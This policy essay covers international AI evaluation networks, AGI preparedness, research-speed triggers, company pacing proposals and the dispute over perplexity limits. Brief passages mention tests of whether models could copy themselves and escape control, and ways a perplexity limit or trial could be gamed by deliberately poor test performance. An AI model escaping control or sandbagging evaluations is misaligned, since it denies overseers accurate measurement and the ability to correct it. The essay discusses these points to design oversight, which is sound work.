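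The British, EU and Australian teams started the hacking tests from the same settings and changed them one at a time. The choice of test affected success more than anything else. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference, and extra randomness worsened the results of only one of the two models. Raising the budget above a million tokens improved results very little, but AISI's later tests with larger budgets showed that this finding soon went out of date. An international standard based on the 2025 result would have made the 2026 models look much weaker than they were.

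The leading institutes ran most of the tests, so the exercises are better evidence about methods than about whether ten institutes would independently reach the same score. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, but Singapore ran them and designed the scoring. Canada is rich, so money alone doesn't explain the division of work. The documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. The United States took no part in the third exercise.

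Adan and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and lead part of the testing. This would slow joint tests, but an institute that has never run one will struggle to spot mistakes in another country's results. A less demanding start would be for each participant to repeat a tenth of the tasks itself.

### What the members agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the network published in February 2026. The network agreed that testers should decide what they want to learn before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, state how uncertain their results are, and consider other languages and cultures. The United States is still in the network, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*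 announced the same agreement.

In July, the network, known by its initials as NAAIMES, published more detailed guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside testers who use existing automated tests. It recommends scoring every model by the same criteria, but allows testers to adapt the prompts to each model when they want to find the most it can do. It also recommends comparing automated marking with human marking on a sample, which is sensible because the two often disagreed in the third exercise.

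The guidance leaves out red-teaming, agents, models' tendencies, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. These are the hardest parts of judging whether a frontier model is dangerous, so two institutes could follow it exactly and still disagree about a release. The members intend to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), but they have not settled how much to share. Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as datasets on weapons and techniques for getting past safeguards.

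Common methods could save a lot of money. If a thorough hacking test of one model costs $500,000, all ten members running it separately would spend $5 million to learn much the same thing. If only two ran it, so that each could check the other, they would spend $1 million and leave $4 million for tests of other dangers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that institutes specialise, with one concentrating on models' internal workings and another on biology.

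Specialisation works only if countries share their confidential findings. In September 2026 the White House temporarily kept new models from AISI, its closest partner. A country that had given up its own tests of models' hacking abilities to rely on America's would have been in a weak position that month.

### Inspectors, certificates and treaties

Members can ignore the network's guidance without any penalty. Some researchers and politicians therefore want a stronger body or a treaty.

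Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would set standards for frontier models, check that companies and data centres follow them, and help more countries benefit from AI. Its first steps would build on the existing network of institutes and end with trial inspections of data centres. A supporting treaty, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules on frontier AI. Belfield expects all this to take years or decades.

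Belfield summarises a different proposal, made by Robert Trager and colleagues in 2023. Their international body would certify each country's system of regulation, much as the UN's civil aviation agency audits how governments supervise airlines. Belfield's agency might send its own inspectors to a data centre in Texas, while a certification body would check whether the American regulator had inspected it properly. Governments might accept certification sooner, because foreign inspectors would see fewer company secrets. However, a regulator can have excellent rules and nobody to enforce them, so the certifiers would need to watch some real inspections and tests.

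Countries could start with a convention, which would not require a new agency. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included one among its suggestions for governing AI. Countries could promise, for example, to test frontier models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents, and each would enforce these promises under its own law. However, each country would have to trust the others to keep their promises.

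The comparison with nuclear energy works best for training large models. In 2024 Belfield estimated that the biggest training run of 2030 might need five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. A data centre of that size is hard to hide. The supply of advanced chips is also easier to control than the supply of nuclear equipment, because many steps in making the chips can each be done by only one to three companies in the world, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between six and 59 manufacturers.

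Inspectors could check how companies use the chips without reading the companies' data. In one method that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with undeclared training. If a company secretly uses 1% of the chips in a data centre, an auditor who checks 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of picking at least one that is being used secretly.

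But this shows only that a chip is in use, not whether the model is dangerous. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much plutonium a country has, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough to possibly make a bomb. There is no comparable threshold of computation above which a model becomes dangerous, so an AI agency would need skilled evaluators as well as inspectors. Plutonium is also hard to make and move, while anyone can copy a finished model in hours. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced the computation needed or if companies could spread training across many sites.

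Critics also object that the main powers do not agree on the danger. Belfield replied in 2024 that they agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that evaluations would supply more evidence. The evidence has grown since then, as AI agents have broken into real companies' systems. But governments that agree on the danger may still refuse to let foreigners inspect their leading companies, and the United States still prefers voluntary commitments to binding rules.

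The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty avoided part of that problem by requiring full inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons and letting the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open. An AI agency that gave the leading powers the same exemption would miss most frontier models. Certifying national regulators is a more realistic first step, because the United States and China could each run their own inspections.

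### The UN, Shanghai and Paris

Some newer initiatives are much less ambitious than an inspection agency. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report in July 2026, and governments held their first UN dialogue on governing AI in Geneva the same month. The panel assesses existing research and has no power to demand a model from a company. It can still help governments that have no testers of their own by explaining which published results deserve confidence.

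Also in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization. Qiao and colleagues write that its purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI, but this does not give it a right to test models. Its main value for evaluation may be diplomatic, because China is outside the network of institutes and the new organisation could arrange joint tests between Chinese evaluators and the network's members. Qiao and colleagues recommend that countries begin by comparing methods and only gradually explore accepting each other's results.

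Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

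Because developers signed it themselves, the Paris Call could open more models to outside testers than either the UN panel or the Shanghai organisation can. But the words "where appropriate" make it easy for a company to refuse. The promise of alerts may be more useful, since most countries have no stable arrangements for warning each other. That promise sets no deadline, though, so a company could wait almost a month to tell a government about a break-in, as OpenAI did with Australia in 2026, and still claim to have kept it.

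## How governments can plan for AGI without knowing when it will arrive

Governments that struggle to keep up with today's models also have to prepare for AGI, although experts disagree about when it will arrive and what would count as AGI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this kind of dilemma in 1980. A technology is easy to control when it is new, but nobody knows yet which controls it needs. By the time the harm is obvious, people depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

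The EU's computation threshold came early, as legislators agreed on it in 2023, before developers began to add much capability by letting models compute for longer when they answer. A rule can also come too late. If hospitals let AI agents handle prescriptions for five years and a regulator then found the agents unsafe, it could not simply switch them off, because the staff who used to do the work would have left.

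Officials can partly avoid the problem of not knowing when AGI will arrive by asking how long each preparation takes. Suppose a secure laboratory for testing advanced models takes three years to build and a new reporting form takes three months. A government that waits until AGI seems 18 months away will have the form in time but not the laboratory. Governments should therefore start slow preparations early, even if the evidence is weak, and can leave quick ones until later.

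### Measuring progress

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, who worked at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments measure AI themselves, as they measure inflation. In 2019, for example, NIST tested more than 100 face recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Companies keep updating such systems, so a one-off test soon goes out of date. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to repeat their measurements regularly, because a change over time is more informative than a single figure.

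They also wanted governments to follow research before it reached products, by tracking papers, benchmark scores, spending and computing power. If officials knew where companies were using the most computing power, they could tell early which companies were likely to build highly capable systems.

Governments have since built some of this. Whittlestone and Clark expected officials to test only models that any customer could buy, but AISI tests unreleased models and publishes trends. The EU also requires companies to give notice of very large training runs. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without good monitoring, new systems would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried rules. The American ban on two Anthropic models in June 2026 looks like an example, even though the United States had a testing centre by then. Whittlestone and Clark had warned that a measurement body can fail because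 it isn't connected to the officials who make decisions.

The most important thing to measure now is how far AI is automating AI research, because that could speed up everything else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models could hardly program four years earlier but now produced most of the leading developers' code. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa replied, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that this only shows the technology is helpful.

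Giansiracusa has a point, because the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how fast research goes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on coding. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project still takes 64 days. Even if coding took no time, choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results would still take 60 days.

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are also unreliable. In early 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and allowed AI tools on a random half of them. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may still misjudge their own speed. A better measure would compare similar research teams working with and without the newest model. Governments would need AI companies' help to run such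 a trial and to learn how many months a company's best internal model is ahead of its best public one.

### Triggers

A trigger is a commitment to act when a stated sign appears. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends "if-then" triggers that automatically tighten access, add independent review or suspend a system. American law already uses a trigger to extend unemployment benefits in a state when its insured unemployment rate reaches 5% and is at least 20% above its average for the same weeks of the previous two years. The extension doesn't require anyone to predict a recession or pass a law during one.

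A trigger for AI research could be set off when the newest models make research at least twice as fast as it is with models from a year earlier. Every six months, each leading developer would give ten small research problems to pairs of similar teams, with one team in each pair using the developer's best internal model and the other using a year-old model. The American testing centre would choose the problems, assign the models at random and time the work.

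If the teams with the newest model finish in half the time or less on average, the centre's director has seven days to tell the Commerce Secretary and Congress. The developer must then let government evaluators in, and the centre repeats the trial with new problems within a month. If the second trial gives the same result, the developer may not use its newest model for AI research for 60 days. The secretary can lift this restriction but must publish the reasons.

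If luck produces a false alarm in 10% of trials and the errors are independent, two false alarms in a row happen only 1% of the time. The second trial takes a month, so the easier step, admitting evaluators, follows the first trial. A developer could still cheat by telling the teams with the new model to work slowly, so the evaluators would need to see the teams' records.

Congress would have to create this trigger, because the White House order of June 2026 deals with cyber abilities and rules out mandatory licensing.

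### Scenarios and exercises

Planners use scenarios to find out which policies would work in several possible futures. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to accelerating progress. According to Xavier, the OECD could not rule out any of them and did not assign them probabilities. In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science drew up five scenarios for 2030. In one, AI disappoints, and in another a company launches a system that it calls AGI.

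Xavier suggests that institutions check whether their rules would still work if progress slowed, continued or accelerated. The table applies this check to four possible measures.

| Measure | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring more government testers | Useful for existing models | Needed to keep up | Essential, but hiring may be too slow |
| A fixed computation threshold | Stays accurate longest | Needs regular changes | Soon covers the wrong models |
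| Retraining for displaced workers | Modest demand | Growing demand | May not keep pace with job losses |
| Limits on using AI for AI research | Cost time for little benefit | Worth having ready | Could buy months |

Governments should start hiring people to test AI models now, because testers take years to train and would be useful in all three futures. Limits on AI research are worthwhile only if progress is fast, so it is better to design them to take effect only if progress reaches a point set in advance.

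Exercises test whether officials could carry out a plan. In June 2024 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry to practise responding to an AI security incident. In January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information that drew on the exercise. An AGI exercise could start with a company telling ministers that its new model does most of the company's research, while a rival says the claim is false. Ministers would have to decide whom to send to check the claim, what access to demand and what to tell the public.

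Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the lessons. Britain rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016 and found its plans inadequate, but it had not carried out most of the recommendations when COVID-19 arrived. Each recommendation from such an exercise needs a named official and a deadline.

### Laws that can change

Legislators can write a law's purpose and limits into the statute and let a regulator set the technical details. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the Commission can change the computation threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, which they can extend to six. To delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems, however, the EU had to pass another law. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update definitions such as "frontier developer",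 but legislators must make the changes themselves.

Delegation gives officials power without much debate, and critics of the British cyber bill object to this. Legislators can limit that power by listing what officials may change and making each change expire after, say, two years unless a vote confirms it.

A whole law can have an expiry date too. In 2014 the British Parliament passed an emergency surveillance law in a few days but made it expire at the end of 2016, which forced MPs to debate a replacement. Expiry dates suit powers that a government takes in a hurry. A fixed review date is better for safety duties, because companies opposed to a duty could wait for it to lapse if it had an expiry date. Xavier recommends that public institutions review their own AI rules every three or six months, looking at incidents, near misses and changes in what AI systems do unsupervised. He has not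 tested this framework. A legislature could not work at that pace, but a regulator could.

### Government bodies that deal with AGI

The clearest official mandate to plan for AGI comes from the United States. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. The final version, Section 1535 of the defence law for fiscal 2026, renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Its members are senior defence officials. Lawfare explains that they must forecast AI development, assess what adversaries are building and plan for systems such as AGI. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) notes that they must also write a "proactive policy" for evaluating and governing advanced systems.

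The U.S. Congress told the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, with meetings every quarter and a report due by 31 January 2027. On that schedule, the committee should have met at least twice by December, but the Pentagon does not seem to have announced any meetings. Senior officials also need staff to do the analysis, and the Pentagon has struggled to find people for similar work. Its office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

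The administration uses "super intelligence" for any AI, so the name of the White House's Super Intelligence Force does not mean that it is a second AGI body. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the force, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Its job is to carry out the voluntary pledge that six AI companies signed in September. Daws (2026) adds in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards.

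The pledge leaves room for tougher rules because it says its measures may eventually belong in law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Neither Britain nor the EU appears to have a comparable committee, but both deal with some of the same dangers without naming AGI. AISI studies whether models could copy themselves and escape control, and the EU's code of practice makes developers consider loss of control. A tester can measure self-replication without deciding whether a model counts as AGI, which avoids much of the argument over definitions.

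In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention both to developing a form of AI and to preventing its risks. The Chinese phrase it used can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which already existed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such a hotline would be useful whichever meaning the Politburo intended.

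### The companies' proposals to slow down

On 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed ways to limit the speed of AI development, which people in the field call pacing. Noahpinion, an economics blog, explains that slowing down could give people time to take other precautions, such as improving security around biological laboratories.

Amodei wants a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators inside companies with roughly the same access as employees, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the frontier. The government could block a release or an internal training run, but only through a defined procedure. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a much more capable model on 1 March, a 90-day wait would stop it from using the model to build better ones until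 30 May.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. It has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what each step would achieve. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays, which are very uncertain:

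| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up as progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. A waiting period delays them more because it applies to every new model and limits the research.

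Lifland thinks even the longer wait is too short, because the group expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down for years. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. If Lifland is right about how long the safety work will take, a national waiting period could give testers time to finish their work, but it would be too short to make superintelligent AI safe.

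Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than the federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about frontier models but thinks federal law could override state law on deepfakes and child safety. States have been active on these present harms, so Congress should at least match the states' protections before replacing them.

The Next Web reported a different proposal by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. Their suggested metric, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

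### The dispute over perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually followed the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

Suppose a model reads three tokens after giving them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and it can keep registering small improvements, unlike a test on which models can get full marks.

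On 4 December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting a newspaper article. Kaplan warned that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning and would be easy to game. A company might, for example, train a model to predict the test text badly while leaving its other skills intact.

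Human ability is also an awkward baseline for perplexity, because language models passed people at predicting text years ago. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that even a small version of GPT-3, which could do very little useful work, was better at it than people. Perplexity could still help track training, but a limit should also depend on how well models complete long tasks and speed up research.

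### What public capacity a limit would need

A public body would have to check that companies obey a limit. If the limit were on perplexity, the body would need secret test passages and access to models during training. If it were a waiting period, the body would need to know which model each research team was using and to settle borderline cases, such as an engineer asking the new model to fix a bug in the program that filters training data.

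Placing four evaluators inside each of six companies would cost $6 million a year at $250,000 per evaluator, or 60% of the American testing centre's budget. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the centre to receive at least $84 million a year and be allowed to advise senior officials directly. It also wants the White House to give each agency a clear role and intelligence agencies to collect more on foreign AI development. Without that intelligence, the government could not tell whether a domestic slowdown was helping a foreign rival.

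Political support for longer waits is uncertain. A draft of the June 2026 order asked companies for 90 days of early access to their models, but the president cut this to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

### The sceptics

Sceptics argue that AGI is too vague to plan for and that talk of it helps AI companies. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, because some of their commercial terms depended on whether it had. If two business partners needed a panel to settle the question, a law that took effect "when AGI arrives" would probably end up in court.

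The computer scientist Mark Riedl, quoted by Scientific American, accuses the big companies of joining a "hype train" about AI that improves itself. To such critics, Anthropic's warnings look like a business strategy that draws regulators' attention to the frontier while the company races towards it. The companies benefit greatly from seeming powerful. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes how Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Costly rules could also protect the leading companies from smaller ones, although a shared ceiling on capability would give the smaller ones time to catch up.

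Vagueness is a strong objection to any rule that depends on the word AGI, but most of the measures above don't depend on it. Testers, incident reports, regular monitoring, exercises and review dates would help with hacking by AI agents, fraud and job losses even if AGI never came. Governments can also base triggers on what they observe, such as a doubling in the speed of research.

A few measures make little sense unless AI might soon become much more capable. They include a waiting period on AI research, a ceiling on capability, an international slowdown and a Pentagon committee on AGI. The committee would cost little, so even a small chance of AGI justifies it. The other three could delay new medicines and other useful products, so governments should not impose them just because a company predicts AGI. Legislators could pass a waiting period now but leave it inactive until repeated trials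 show that AI is speeding up AI research.
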